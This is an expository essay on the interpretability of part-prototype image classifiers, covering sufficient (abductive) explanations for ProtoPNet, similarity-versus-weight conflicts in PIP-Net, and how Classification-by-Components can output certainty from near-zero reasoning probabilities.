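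Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, called an explanation "optimistic" if it seems to guarantee a decision but doesn't. They worked with boosted trees, which classify by adding up the scores of small decision trees, and with Anchor, a popular post-hoc method that looks for short rules that seem to settle a decision. In a small collection of animal descriptions, Anchor's explanation for classifying a pit viper as a reptile was that it has no hair, gives no milk and, according to the data, has no teeth or fins. But the same collection includes a toad that meets all four conditions, and the trees classify it as an amphibian. An explanation that does guarantee "reptile" has six conditions, including having a tail and no legs, which exclude the toad.

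A sufficient explanation of this kind is known as an abductive explanation. For photographs, the stated facts would usually be pixel values, which creates two problems. The calculation becomes intractable for large networks, and a set of pixels is not much of a reason to a human reader. Soria and colleagues' abductive latent explanations (ALEs) instead state facts about the backbone's grid of vectors, such as how similar a patch is to a prototype. Write f(x) for the grid of an image x, and φ for the conditions that the explanation places on it. The image being explained must satisfy φ, and the explanation is an ALE for label c if

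for every image x: if f(x) satisfies φ, then the model labels x as c

An ALE is minimal if removing any of its items would break the guarantee.

Nobody can test every image, so Soria and colleagues use a worst-case check. The stated facts give each activation aⱼ a lower and an upper limit. Because the head is linear, a rival class k is ahead of the predicted class c by

score of k − score of c = Σⱼ (weight of j for k − weight of j for c) × aⱼ

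plus a constant if the head has one. To make this as large as possible, the check sets an activation to its upper limit if the prototype has more weight for k than for c, and to its lower limit otherwise. If k still can't overtake c, the explanation rules it out. An explanation that rules out every rival passes the check and is guaranteed to be sufficient. One that fails might still be sufficient, because the check allows combinations of activations that may never occur together.

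To build a list of top prototypes, the algorithm adds prototypes one at a time, from highest activation to lowest. After each addition, it lowers the limit on the activations of unlisted prototypes, repeats the check and drops any rivals that can no longer win. It stops when no rivals are left. The result is the shortest list in order of activation that passes the check, but a list that skipped some prototypes could be shorter.

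Soria and colleagues also derived tighter limits from the geometry of latent space. Suppose a patch is at distance 1 from a head prototype, which is at distance 5 from a wing prototype. By the triangle inequality, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the wing prototype, so its similarity to the wing under ProtoPNet's formula is at most about 0.06. The hypersphere method combines several distances. If two prototypes are 5 apart and a patch is 3 from one and 4 from the other, the patch must lie inside a ball of radius 2.4 around a point between them. The distance to a third prototype can shrink the ball but never enlarge it.

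These limits apply to one patch at a time, so each item in a geometric explanation pairs a patch with a prototype. The algorithm adds pairs until the explanation passes the check, then removes any unnecessary ones. The number of pairs isn't comparable to the number of prototypes in a top-k list, because each prototype belongs to 49 pairs on a 7 by 7 grid.

### How long the lists become

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class on each of seven image collections and measured how many top prototypes a list needed to pass the check. The table gives the average list lengths.

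| Images | Prototypes | All decisions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

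A user might read through nine matches for a handwritten digit, but not 239 for a bird. On CIFAR-100, the average list includes about 90% of the model's prototypes.

In every collection that has figures for both, wrong decisions need longer lists than correct ones, and on cars the lists are more than eleven times as long. With the triangle method, every wrongly labelled bird that Soria and colleagues sampled needed all 98,000 patch-prototype pairs. This is probably because wrong labels tend to win by small margins, so even a little uncertainty about the unlisted prototypes means another label could still win. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of an explanation as a sign that the model is unsure. The margin, which the model already computes, may work just as well.

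In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to other designs in *Beyond $L_2$*, comparing ProtoPNet, PIP-Net, TesNet and a model whose prototypes are Gaussian distributions instead of points. The table gives the average number of top prototypes needed, plus or minus the spread, followed in brackets by that average as a percentage of the model's prototypes. The count for TesNet on pets is calculated from its percentage.

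| Design | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 ± 254 (20%) | 99 ± 72 (27%) | 314 ± 218 (16%) |
| PIP-Net | 135 ± 29 (18%) | 131 ± 13 (17%) | 18 ± 38 (2%) |
| TesNet | 295 ± 166 (29%) | about 16 ± 18 (4%) | 58 ± 156 (3%) |
| Gaussian | 257 ± 237 (25%) | 63 ± 34 (17%) | 95 ± 211 (5%) |

The design with the shortest lists varies by collection. PIP-Net has the shortest lists for birds and flowers but the longest for pets, while TesNet has the shortest for pets and the longest for flowers. List length also varies between trained models of the same design. The ProtoPNet in this comparison needed an average of 314 prototypes per bird and the one from the 2025 experiments needed 239, though both labelled about 84 per cent of the birds correctly. So a difference of this size between two designs could be due to training.

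The order in which the algorithm adds prototypes also affects the length of the list. For PIP-Net, Soria and colleagues also tried starting with the prototypes that have weight for the predicted class. This shortened the average list for pets from 131 prototypes to 30, but lengthened the average list for birds from 2 per cent of the prototypes to 28 per cent. The length of a list therefore depends on both the model and the method, and is only an upper limit on how many facts the decision needs.

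Soria and colleagues prefer to compare designs by percentage because the models have different numbers of prototypes. Percentages are reasonable for comparing architectures, but users have to read the actual items. On flowers, one of PIP-Net's geometric methods uses only 0.2 per cent of the possible pairs, which is still 250 pairs.

The geometric methods had to be adapted to each design. They use angles to set the limits for TesNet and convert each score back into an ordinary distance for the Gaussian model. For PIP-Net, they use the fact that the scores at each grid position add up to 1, so if one prototype has 0.9, all the others together have only 0.1. These methods can be slow. On birds, the hypersphere method averaged about 41 minutes per explanation for ProtoPNet, and the geometric methods for TesNet and the Gaussian model ran out of time.

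### Whether the usual ten-item lists mislead

The 2025 averages can't show what share of explanations are misleading. Soria and colleagues inferred from them that "nearly all" the usual ProtoPNet explanations for their models are misleading, since the average list needed more than ten items on every collection except MNIST. But if nine in ten correct decisions about cars needed five items and the rest needed 78, the average would be 12.3, as in the table, and a ten-item list would still be enough for 90 per cent of these photographs.

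The averages do set a minimum for the share of photographs that need more than ten items, because no list can be longer than the number of prototypes in the model. That minimum is 0.8 per cent for cars (where the average is 24.9 items), 12 per cent for birds and 90 per cent for CIFAR-100. So the averages support "nearly all" for CIFAR-100 but not for cars or birds.

Where the spread from 2026 is much larger than the average, as for TesNet on birds, a few very long lists must be pulling the average up, and the typical list is probably much shorter. Where the spread is small, few lists can be far below the average. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in statistics, uses the average and the spread to give the minimum share of lists that exceed a given length. If the spreads are standard deviations over photographs, at least 66 per cent of the bird photographs needed more than ten items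 with ProtoPNet. For PIP-Net, the minimum is 99 per cent on pets but only 4 per cent on birds. Most ten-item lists for ProtoPNet's birds therefore fail the check, as do nearly all for PIP-Net's pets. For several other combinations, the published figures are not enough to tell.

Failing the check is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In the worst case for a bird, one of the winning species' unlisted prototypes might drop to zero while a nearly identical one stays high, though no patch could be close to one and far from the other. Results on CIFAR-10 suggest how much such impossible combinations matter. That model's grid has only one cell, so a patch-prototype pair is just a prototype and the two counts are comparable. The triangle method, which excludes many impossible combinations, reduced the average from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7. Soria and colleagues describe the length of their explanations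 as a finding about the networks and not a limitation of the method, but here most of the length came from the method. To follow the shorter explanation, however, a reader would need the distances between the model's prototypes as well as the list.

Even the geometric methods allow grids of vectors that no photograph would produce. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) and *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) both show that excluding impossible cases can make a sufficient explanation shorter. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. If pregnant men count as possible, explaining a "no" requires saying that the person is not a woman and is not pregnant. If pregnant men are ruled out, the first fact is enough. Similarly, a ten-item list that fails the check might still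 guarantee the label for every possible photograph. But nobody has a description of which activations real photographs can produce, so the check can't include this restriction.

One alternative is to check an explanation only against known cases. Cooper and Amgoud show that this is much faster but gives up what they call coherence, the property that explanations of opposite decisions never fit the same possible case. Suppose a classifier's explanation for calling a mouse a mammal is that it gives milk, and its explanation for calling an eagle a non-mammal is that it lays eggs. Both explanations work for a collection without a platypus, but a platypus fits both because it gives milk and lays eggs. A list of prototypes that works for all the known bird photographs could fail on the next one in the same way.

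The toad was a real entry in the animal data, but the second penguin is only a set of five activations that Soria and colleagues chose as an illustration. Two real photographs will almost never share ten activations exactly. The practical danger is that two photographs with different labels can have lists that look the same to a user, with the same prototypes and nearly the same scores. Searching a test set for such pairs would measure how often the usual lists mislead people about real images. The experiments on list length don't measure that, but they do show that users shouldn't treat a ten-item list as a guarantee unless it has passed the check.

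### Several sufficient explanations of one decision

A decision can have more than one minimal sufficient explanation. In an example from Darwiche and Hirth, a college admissions classifier accepts applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, high grades, or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. "He passed and has applied before" guarantees his admission, and so does "he passed and has work experience". The two explanations are compatible, and Darwiche and Hirth combine them into the "complete reason" that he passed and has applied before or has work experience.

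The first penguin's label also has several sufficient explanations. Suppose no activation can exceed 9.2, ProtoPNet's score for an exact match when ε is 0.0001. Suppose also that leaving a prototype off the list no longer implies that it scored lower. One minimal explanation then has three items: emperor beak 1, neck patch 3 and royal beak 8. In the worst case, the royal class wins by 126 points to 104.4. Another minimal explanation leaves out the neck patch and has four items: emperor beak 1, back and belly 1, royal beak 8 and crests 2. Its worst case is a royal win by 115 points to 109.

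These explanations would conflict only if a reader took "sufficient" to mean "necessary". Such a reader might think from the first that the label depended on the neck patch scoring as low as 3. The second shows that the neck patch could have scored 9.2 without changing the label, as long as the other four activations stayed the same. Darwiche and Hirth call a fact necessary if it appears in every sufficient explanation of a decision. For the penguin, only the scores of the two beaks are necessary in this sense. If the emperor beak had scored 9.2 and nothing else had changed, the emperor class would have won by 129 points to 115. But the emperor beak's score of 1 ties for last place in the original list.

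## A crow classified as a raven: similarity against weight

ProtoPNet adds up so many prototypes that any readable list must omit most of them. Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net to use far fewer, so that a user could read every prototype behind a decision. But even with only a few prototypes, the one that best matches a photograph can support a different class from the one the model picks. Saralajew and colleagues give the example of a fish crow that PIP-Net labelled a common raven.

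### How PIP-Net scores a class

In PIP-Net, a prototype is one of the numbers in the backbone's output and has no stored vector of its own. With ConvNeXt-tiny, the more accurate of the two backbones that Nauta and colleagues tested, there are 768 of these numbers at every grid position. The grid is 26 by 26, much finer than ProtoPNet's 7 by 7, and neighbouring positions correspond to overlapping patches of the photograph. At each position, the softmax turns the 768 numbers z into similarities that share a total of 1:

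similarity to prototype d = exp(z_d) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

Nauta and colleagues interpret this as the probability that the patch belongs to prototype d. The prototype's activation is its highest similarity over all 676 positions. Different prototypes can match best in different places, so several activations can be close to 1 at once. In one of Nauta and colleagues' examples, six prototypes have activations of 0.9, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1, which means the model has found three of the six parts.

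The head adds up contributions as ProtoPNet's does, but it has no negative weights, and training pushes most weights to zero. Nauta and colleagues compare the result to a scoring sheet, on which a part adds points for a class if it is present and nothing if it is absent. A photograph of something unfamiliar should score close to zero for every class, so the model can abstain.

For birds, 99.3 per cent of the weights are zero. That leaves between five and six prototypes per species, so a user would have little to read, as the table shows. Each prototype in use counts for about two species on average.

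| Images | Prototypes in use | Prototypes behind one decision, all classes | Predicted class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 495 | 10 | 4 |
| Cars | 515 | 9 | 4 |
| Pets | 172 | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns count only activations above 0.1. This leaves out nothing that affects the result, because PIP-Net ignores lower activations when it classifies an image (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*).

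### The feathers and the beak

Saralajew and colleagues describe ravens as having hooked beaks and areas of larger feathers, and crows as having streamlined beaks and small feathers. In their photograph of the fish crow, the most similar prototype was a feather pattern that correctly indicated a crow. A hooked-beak prototype was less similar, but it had a larger weight, and the model chose "raven".

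Suppose the feather prototype has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 5 for the crow, so it adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points to the crow's score. The beak prototype has an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 14 for the raven, so it adds 0.5 × 14 = 7 points to the raven's score. If no other prototype contributes, the model classifies the bird as a raven.

A reader who ranks the parts by activation would see the feathers first and think the model relied mainly on a crow's feathers. Ranking by contribution puts the beak first, which suggests that the model relied mainly on a raven's beak. The first ranking would lead a reader to expect the label to depend on the feathers, but covering them would only widen the raven's lead. The label does depend on the beak, as the second ranking suggests, because the crow wins once the beak's activation falls below about 0.32.

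The two rankings conflict, although both are accurate. The ranking by contribution explains this classification better, but it can mislead when classes share prototypes. Suppose the photograph also matches a black-tail prototype, with an activation of 0.8 and a weight of 10 for both species.

| Prototype (illustrative) | Activation | Points for crow | Points for raven | Raven's gain over crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
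| Small feathers | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Black tail | 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hooked beak | 0.5 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | | 12.5 | 15 | 2.5 |

The tail now contributes most to the raven's score, but it has no effect on which of the two species the classifier picks. The last column compares the contributions to both classes, which shows what decided between them.

Saralajew and colleagues' second example involves a shared prototype of this kind. Scarlet and summer tanagers have similarly coloured heads but differently coloured wings. PIP-Net uses the same head prototype for both species but gives it more weight for the scarlet tanager, which led it to misclassify a photograph. The prototype's activation is the same for both species, so "this head looks like that head" supports either label equally, and only the weights separate them. Saralajew and colleagues think the result would probably have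 been a tie if each class's weights had to add up to 1, as they do in their replacement for the classification head.

Neither example shows how often the rankings disagree, and Saralajew and colleagues don't report a count. Disagreements should become rarer as PIP-Net's training succeeds, since it pushes similarities towards 0 or 1. If the feathers and the beak both had an activation of 1, they would tie in the activation ranking, and the weights alone would determine how much each part counted.

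### Why the closest prototype need not decide

Saralajew and colleagues argue that the problem goes well beyond PIP-Net, because the heads of most part-prototype classifiers are radial basis function (RBF) networks. An RBF network is an older kind of model that stores a set of points, called centres, and measures how far an input is from each of them. It then scores each class with a weighted sum:

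score of class c = Σⱼ (weight of centre j for c) × φ(distance to centre j)

The function φ usually gets smaller as the distance grows. In ProtoPNet, the centres are the prototypes and φ is the logarithmic similarity formula.

Older prototype classifiers often use a winner-takes-all rule instead, which gives an input the class of its nearest prototype. With that rule, the nearest prototype fully explains the label. With a weighted sum, a less similar prototype k contributes more than a more similar prototype j whenever

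weight of k / weight of j > activation of j / activation of k

In the crow example, the left side is 14 / 5 = 2.8 and the right side is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Without a limit on the weights, a prototype can have almost no similarity to the image and still contribute the most.

PIP-Net is not strictly an RBF network, because its softmax scores don't depend on a distance from a centre. Saralajew and colleagues' comparison of designs lists PIP-Net's similarity as a "softmax dot product". The argument still applies, because it depends on the weights in the sum, not on how similarity is measured.

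This matters more when the weights are more unequal. ProtoPNet's training penalises only the weights between prototypes and other classes, so nothing directly limits a prototype's weight for its own class. In Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example, however, the three weights shown are so close that ranking the prototypes by contribution instead of activation could change their order only if two activations were within about 6.5 per cent of each other. The problem can therefore be nearly absent in one trained model and severe in another with the same kind of head.

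Saralajew and colleagues also say that large weights break "the paradigm that the most similar centroids (or prototypes) define the class label". But Chen and colleagues described ProtoPNet's prediction as a weighted combination of similarities, and never promised that the most similar prototype would determine the class. There are good reasons to weight some parts more than others. A birdwatcher might reasonably trust a partial view of a distinctive beak over a clear view of ordinary black feathers. The weights were wrong for the misclassified fish crow, but that doesn't mean the most similar prototype should always determine the class.

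### Blue jays, green jays and the size of the weights

Saralajew and colleagues also cite PIP-Net's average weights, 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, as evidence that the model overemphasises small similarities. If these are averages over the non-zero weights, a typical blue jay prototype needs an activation of 0.62 to contribute as much as a perfectly matched green jay prototype.

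That doesn't necessarily give the blue jay an advantage, because a class's highest possible score depends on the sum of its weights. If the blue jay had three prototypes and the green jay five, their highest possible scores would be nearly equal, at 42.3 and 43.5. Saralajew and colleagues also plot the weights for other species and find large differences, but these differences alone can't show that the model favours some species over others.

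PIP-Net's training method may explain why the weights are so large. The weights start close to 1, and training sets any below 0.001 to zero but has no upper limit. During training only, the model converts each class score s to log(s² + 1) before applying a softmax across the classes, which gives the class a probability of

(s² + 1) / Σₖ (sₖ² + 1)

where the sum runs over all classes. If the other 199 bird species score zero, the correct one needs a score of about 42 to reach a probability of 90 per cent. With an ordinary softmax on the raw scores, 7.5 would be enough. A species with three fully matched prototypes would need an average weight of about 14 to reach 42, and a species with five would need about 8.5. These figures are rough, because training also adjusts the exponent, which is 2 in the formula. But they suggest that a large weight can simply mean that a species has few prototypes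 to share the work.

Nauta and colleagues added the logarithm to get sparser weights and shorter explanations. If this account is right, the logarithm also made the weights larger, so a short explanation is easier to read but its activations are a poorer guide to what determined the classification.

Saralajew and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that the scores are hard to compare. A total of 20 might mean that the model found nearly all of the parts for one species, but only half of them for another. When Nauta and colleagues tested whether PIP-Net could reject unfamiliar images, they set a separate threshold for each class. But the model chooses a label by comparing the raw totals.

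### When a user sees the whole sum

The best defence of PIP-Net is that its activations, weights and contributions are all available, and together they give the exact score for every class. For the fish crow, the full sum would show the strong feather match, the weaker beak match and the weight that reversed their order. The two conflicting explanations are both summaries of this sum, so a reader who has all of it can see why they differ.

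This defence is much stronger for PIP-Net than for ProtoPNet, which sums 2,000 activations. An average bird decision in PIP-Net involves about ten prototypes with roughly two non-zero weights each, so the calculation would fit in a table of ten rows. With a note that all other prototypes count as zero, the table would be a sufficient explanation. Soria and colleagues needed longer lists for PIP-Net, perhaps because their limits on unlisted prototypes don't use the 0.1 cut-off.

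Whether a user gets such a table depends on the software and on what its developers choose to display. PIP-Net's software saves each match's contribution, activation and weight in a separate folder for each top-scoring class. A user who opens only the predicted class's folder sees that class's exact score but not the scores of its rivals. In the illustrative table, the raven's scoring sheet would list the tail and the beak but leave out the feathers, the most similar prototype in the photograph, because they have no weight for the raven.

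Other researchers describe PIP-Net's explanations in ways that would select different prototypes. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on classifying chest X-rays, describes them as the prototypes with large contributions to a class. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which lets users correct a model's prototypes, describes them as those whose weight for the predicted class is above a threshold. Soria and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's usual list as based on activation. If an explanation could show only one prototype from the illustrative table, it would show the tail if selected by contribution, the beak if selected by weight and the feathers if selected by activation.

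Choosing strictly by weight would also display a heavily weighted prototype whose activation was almost zero, since every prototype has a best-matching region somewhere in the photograph. A user could then see a hooked beak marked on a bird in which the model had detected none.

These conflicts are much easier to fix than inaccurate heat maps. Without changing the model, the software could show the contributions to the predicted class and the next-highest-scoring class side by side. For the fish crow, the user would see that the beak outweighed the feathers. But the comparison wouldn't explain why the beak's weight was so large, so the user couldn't tell whether the model had learned something useful about ravens or training had inflated the weight.

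## A probabilistic classifier that is certain on almost no evidence

PIP-Net's weights have no upper limit, so a class total of 20 is hard to interpret. One way to avoid this is to build the classification head out of probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues had done so several years earlier in *Classification-by-Components* (2019), and wrote that their model provides "by design a clear interpretation" of how it decides. But in 2024, Saralajew and colleagues found that the model can give a class the highest possible output, 1, even when every part of the image is almost irrelevant by the model's own numbers.

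### Components that must be present, absent or neither

The name comes from recognition-by-components, the psychologist Irving Biederman's theory that people recognise objects by breaking them into simple, generic parts. In the model, all classes share one set of components, and each class has its own plan of which ones an image should and shouldn't contain. For a handwritten 1, a vertical bar should be present and curves should be absent. The short strokes at the top and bottom don't matter, because only some people write them.

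For each class and each component, the model learns three probabilities that add up to 1:

- r⁺, positive reasoning: the component matters and must be present
- r⁻, negative reasoning: the component matters and must be absent
- r⁰, indefinite reasoning: the component doesn't matter

Saralajew and colleagues believed that no earlier model had represented optional parts explicitly. Without the third probability, a part irrelevant to a class would have to be equally likely to be required and forbidden. It would then contribute 0.5 whether or not the image contained it, pulling the class's output towards 0.5.

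To detect a component, the model runs the image and the component through the same backbone and compares the resulting vectors. This comparison gives a number d between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the image contains the component. In the digit experiments, the components are small pictures whose pixels are learned during training, so people can view them without a projection step.

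### From a probability tree to one ratio

The model combines these numbers in a probability tree with five variables. Each fork in the tree represents one question, and each branch has a probability.

| Variable | Question it settles | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Whose plan applies? | One separate subtree per class |
| Component | Which component is under consideration? | 1/K for each of K components |
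| Importance | Does the component matter for this class? | r⁺ + r⁻ |
| Requiredness | If it matters, must it be present? | r⁺ / (r⁺ + r⁻) |
| Detection | Does the image contain it? | d |

A path through the tree is an agreement if the component matters and the image fits the plan, meaning that a component that must be present is detected or one that must be absent is not detected. If the component matters but the image doesn't fit the plan, the path is a disagreement. If the component doesn't matter, the path is neither.

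The output for a class is the probability of agreement, given that the component matters:

output = Σₖ [r⁺ₖ × dₖ + r⁻ₖ × (1 − dₖ)] / Σₖ [r⁺ₖ + r⁻ₖ]

Both sums run over all components. The numerator adds up the evidence that agrees with the class's plan, and the denominator adds up all the evidence that counts, whether or not it agrees.

Suppose the plan for the digit 1 has r⁺ = 0.9 for a vertical bar, r⁻ = 0.8 for a loop and r⁰ = 1 for a bottom stroke. The remaining probability for the bar and the loop goes to r⁰. In some image, the model detects the bar with probability 0.9, the loop with 0.2 and the bottom stroke with 0.7. The bar adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the numerator, the absence of a loop adds 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the bottom stroke adds nothing. The denominator is the total weight of the evidence that counts, 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so the output is 1.45 / 1.7, or about 0.85.

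The model repeats this for every class and picks the class with the highest output. The outputs don't have to add up to 1 across classes, because each measures only how well the image fits one plan. An image can fit the plans for a 4 and a 9 equally well.

### How the amount of evidence drops out

Now multiply every r⁺ and r⁻ of a class by the same factor α, and let r⁰ take up the difference so that each component's three probabilities still add up to 1. The top of the ratio becomes α times as large, and so does the bottom:

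(α × agreeing evidence) / (α × evidence that counts) = agreeing evidence / evidence that counts

The factor cancels, so the output stays the same. Saralajew and colleagues point out that an output of 1 can therefore come from reasoning probabilities close to zero.

The table compares two versions of a class with two components. The first component must be present, and the model detects it with probability 1. The second must be absent, and the model detects it with probability 0.

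| Reasoning probability of each component | Probability that each doesn't matter | Agreeing evidence | Evidence that counts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

The two versions give the same output for every other image too, so no test of accuracy could tell them apart.

The second row is consistent with probability theory. If a town has snow on one day in a hundred and its roads are icy on every snowy day, the probability of ice given snow is 1, even though snow is rare. The model's output is the same kind of conditional probability. Saralajew and colleagues object that this output breaks the design principle that the model should output 1 only when its reasoning is certain. A user would probably also take an output of 1 to mean that the reasoning is certain.

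The 99 per cent is at least as misleading as the output. If someone covers the first component and its detection probability falls from 1 to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0.5 in both versions. A reader who saw that the component had a 99 per cent probability of not mattering would hardly expect its removal to halve the score. The reasoning probabilities and the output both explain the same decision, but they would lead a reader to opposite beliefs about how much the decision depends on that component.

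In a footnote, Saralajew and colleagues relate the indefinite state to Dempster–Shafer theory, a framework for reasoning under uncertainty in which some evidence can remain uncommitted. The theory describes support for a claim as an interval. The lower end counts only the evidence for the claim, and the upper end counts everything that isn't evidence against it. If each component has equal weight, the interval would run from 0.9 to 1 for the first version in the table and from 0.01 to 1 for the second, which makes clear the difference that the ratio hides.

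The rule for combining sources in Dempster–Shafer theory has a similar weakness, because it also divides by what is left after discarding some of the evidence. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives a brain tumour a probability of 99 per cent and meningitis 1 per cent, while a second gives concussion 99 per cent and meningitis 1 per cent. The rule discards everything the doctors disagree about, which leaves meningitis with a probability of 100 per cent. Classification-by-Components discards irrelevance instead of disagreement, but dividing by what is left can likewise turn very little evidence into certainty.

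Showing users the interval wouldn't be enough to repair a trained model. Training compares only the ratios of different classes, so it doesn't push the reasoning probabilities towards a meaningful scale. The lower end of the interval would mostly depend on the probabilities' initial values and how training happened to go.

### What the scaling leaves intact

Dividing all the reasoning probabilities for one class by the same number leaves most of that class's explanation unchanged. If one component has a reasoning probability of 0.8 and another has 0.2, dividing both by ten gives 0.08 and 0.02, and the first still counts four times as much as the second. The components keep the same order, and covering any of them has the same effect as before. A user could ignore the raw probabilities and read each component's share of the evidence that counts, which is 80 and 20 per cent in both cases.

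The indefinite probability also affects how much weight a component has relative to others in its class. If one component has r⁺ = 0.9 and another in the same class has r⁺ = 0.01, with no negative reasoning for either, the first has about 99 per cent of their combined weight. The scaling argument applies only when all of a class's components are scaled together.

Raw probabilities cannot be compared between classes, because each class can have its own factor. Suppose the plan for a 4 has r⁺ = 0.9 for a vertical bar and r⁺ = 0.9 for a corner, while the plan for a 1 has r⁺ = 0.3 for the bar and gives no weight to anything else. The bar then has half of the weight for a 4 and all of it for a 1. Losing the bar would therefore lower the output for the 1 twice as much, even though the bar's raw probability is three times as high for the 4.

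Developers could agree on a convention, such as scaling each class up until its largest r⁺ + r⁻ reaches 1. Both versions in the table would then have reasoning probabilities of 1. This would make the printed numbers unique without changing any prediction, but it would give every class at least one component with no indefinite reasoning. The numbers would still not measure how much evidence the class had.

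There is also no convention that would prevent an output of 1 from depending on very few parts. If a class has r⁺ = 1 for one component and r⁰ = 1 for all the others, a perfect match with that component gives an output of 1. This is less of a problem, since a reader can see from the plan that it involves only one part. But the reader can't tell from the output alone whether one component matched or fifty did.

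### Digits, dalmatians and an altered 4

Some explanations in the original experiments depend on the arbitrary scale, and others don't. On the MNIST digits, Saralajew and colleagues first trained models with ten components. Nearly all of these models learned one component per digit, with strong positive reasoning for that component and indefinite reasoning for the rest. For such a class, the output is the component's detection probability whether r⁺ is 1 or 0.01, so "strong" has no fixed meaning.

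They then allowed only nine components, so one digit, the 1, had none of its own. For this class, the model used weak positive reasoning for four components, but relied mainly on the absence of one that resembles an 8. Saralajew and colleagues interpret this as a requirement that a 1 not look like an 8, which makes sense because an 8 is all curves and usually needs the most ink. Scaling does not change this explanation, because the explanation depends only on which component has the most weight within the class. Both kinds of model labelled about 99.3 per cent of the digits correctly.

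The most detailed explanations came from two models with eight components, each 7 by 7 pixels. Both apply the ratio separately at each position in a 7 by 7 grid and average the results. One model learned a weight for each position and class, and the other weighted all positions equally. Saralajew and colleagues drew heat maps of agreement and disagreement for both models, using shares of the evidence instead of raw reasoning probabilities so that scaling doesn't affect the maps.

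For a clean image of a 4, the first model gave an output of 1. The maps showed that it had learned to look for as little as possible, just a corner on the left and no stroke at the top or bottom. An automatic attack then altered the image slightly until the model misread it. It brightened a few pixels near the top, which changed the detection result at a single position. This counted against the 4, which must have no top stroke, and in favour of the 9, which must have one. The altered image fitted both plans.

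The second model gave the clean 4 a probability of only about 0.8, because a probability of 1 required a perfect fit at every position. An attack on this model worked differently, by adding background noise that lowered the contrast. Saralajew and colleagues concluded that the first model "oversimplifies", as networks tend to when training rewards only correct labels. The first model's output of 1 came from few checks and was easy to undermine, although its reasoning probabilities need not have been small.

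The maps explained why the altered 4 also looked like a 9 to the classification head, but they couldn't explain why a few faint pixels were enough for the backbone to detect a stroke. The researchers attributed both models' weakness to fragile features in the backbone.

For a larger test, they used a model with 5,000 components on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. The components were vectors in the latent space of the backbone, a standard network that they left unchanged. To show what a component represents, they displayed the best-matching region from the training photographs, as ProtoPNet does. The correct class was among the model's top five in 82.4 per cent of cases, about the same as for AlexNet, a network from 2012.

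Many components were useful for several classes. One with a high r⁺ for dalmatians also counted towards hyenas, snow leopards and English setters. The ten components with the highest r⁺ were shown for each of three classes, and the top four had a value of 1.00 in every case. These classes were therefore at the opposite end of the scale from the near-zero case, which shows what the formula permits rather than what training usually produces.

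On average, 5.2 components per class had an r⁺ above 0.75, while 2,782 had an r⁻ above 0.75. Saralajew and colleagues inferred that the model relies heavily on negative reasoning. The counts depend on the scale of the reasoning probabilities, since halving them all would reduce both counts to zero without changing any label. The first count also partly reflects how the model was initialized, because each class began with five components whose r⁺ was at least 0.75. Training did change some of these components, as the fifth-highest component for dalmatians started out as one for English setters.

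The inference is better supported than the counts. The ten values shown for dalmatians add up to 9.11. If this class has about the average number of strongly negative components, those add at least another 2,086 to the evidence that counts, and the ten pictures represent less than 0.5% of the total weight. However, a missing part can raise the outputs of hundreds of classes, so the ten could still influence the label more than their share suggests. Saralajew and colleagues suspected this too, proposing that absent parts sort an image into a rough category and present parts determine the details.

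In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Classification-by-Components* (2019), one reviewer warned that defining a variable for a purpose "doesn't ensure that is what the variables accomplish". The indefinite probability, for example, sounds like the chance that a part is irrelevant, but it only sets the parts' relative weights in the formula. Another reviewer found the digit components easy to interpret but wasn't sure what a component meant for images in general, where the examples looked like training images instead of generic parts.

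### Whether the free scale also spoils training

Saralajew and colleagues attribute poor training to the same flaw. They argue that because many settings of the reasoning probabilities give the ideal output, training can reach many flawed solutions and tends to settle in a bad local minimum, where no small change brings an improvement even though much better solutions exist.

Their evidence is an original-style model they trained on MNIST with 20 components and no backbone. It learned several identical copies of a 0 and no components specific to 4, 5, 8 or 9. Its reasoning probabilities for these four digits were almost the same, so it could do little better than guess between them. A model that recognised the other six digits perfectly and guessed among these four would be right about 70 per cent of the time, which matches the accuracy they measured.

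The model clearly trained badly, but the free scale can't be the whole reason. Scaling a class's probabilities never changes an output, so it can't turn a good classifier into one that guesses. Many ordinary networks train well even though their weights can grow in one layer and shrink in the next without affecting the output. In the 2019 experiments, the original design reached 99.3 per cent on the same digits with half as many components, though it had a backbone to help.

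The scale could still do harm indirectly, by changing how sensitive the output is to each training step. If training adjusts the reasoning probabilities directly, a small increase in r⁺ₖ changes the output at a rate of

(dₖ − output) / evidence that counts

In the two-component example, the evidence that counts is 1.8 in one version and 0.02 in the other. The same step would therefore have 90 times as much effect in the second version, even though the two versions start as identical classifiers. A step size that suits one class could be far too large for another.

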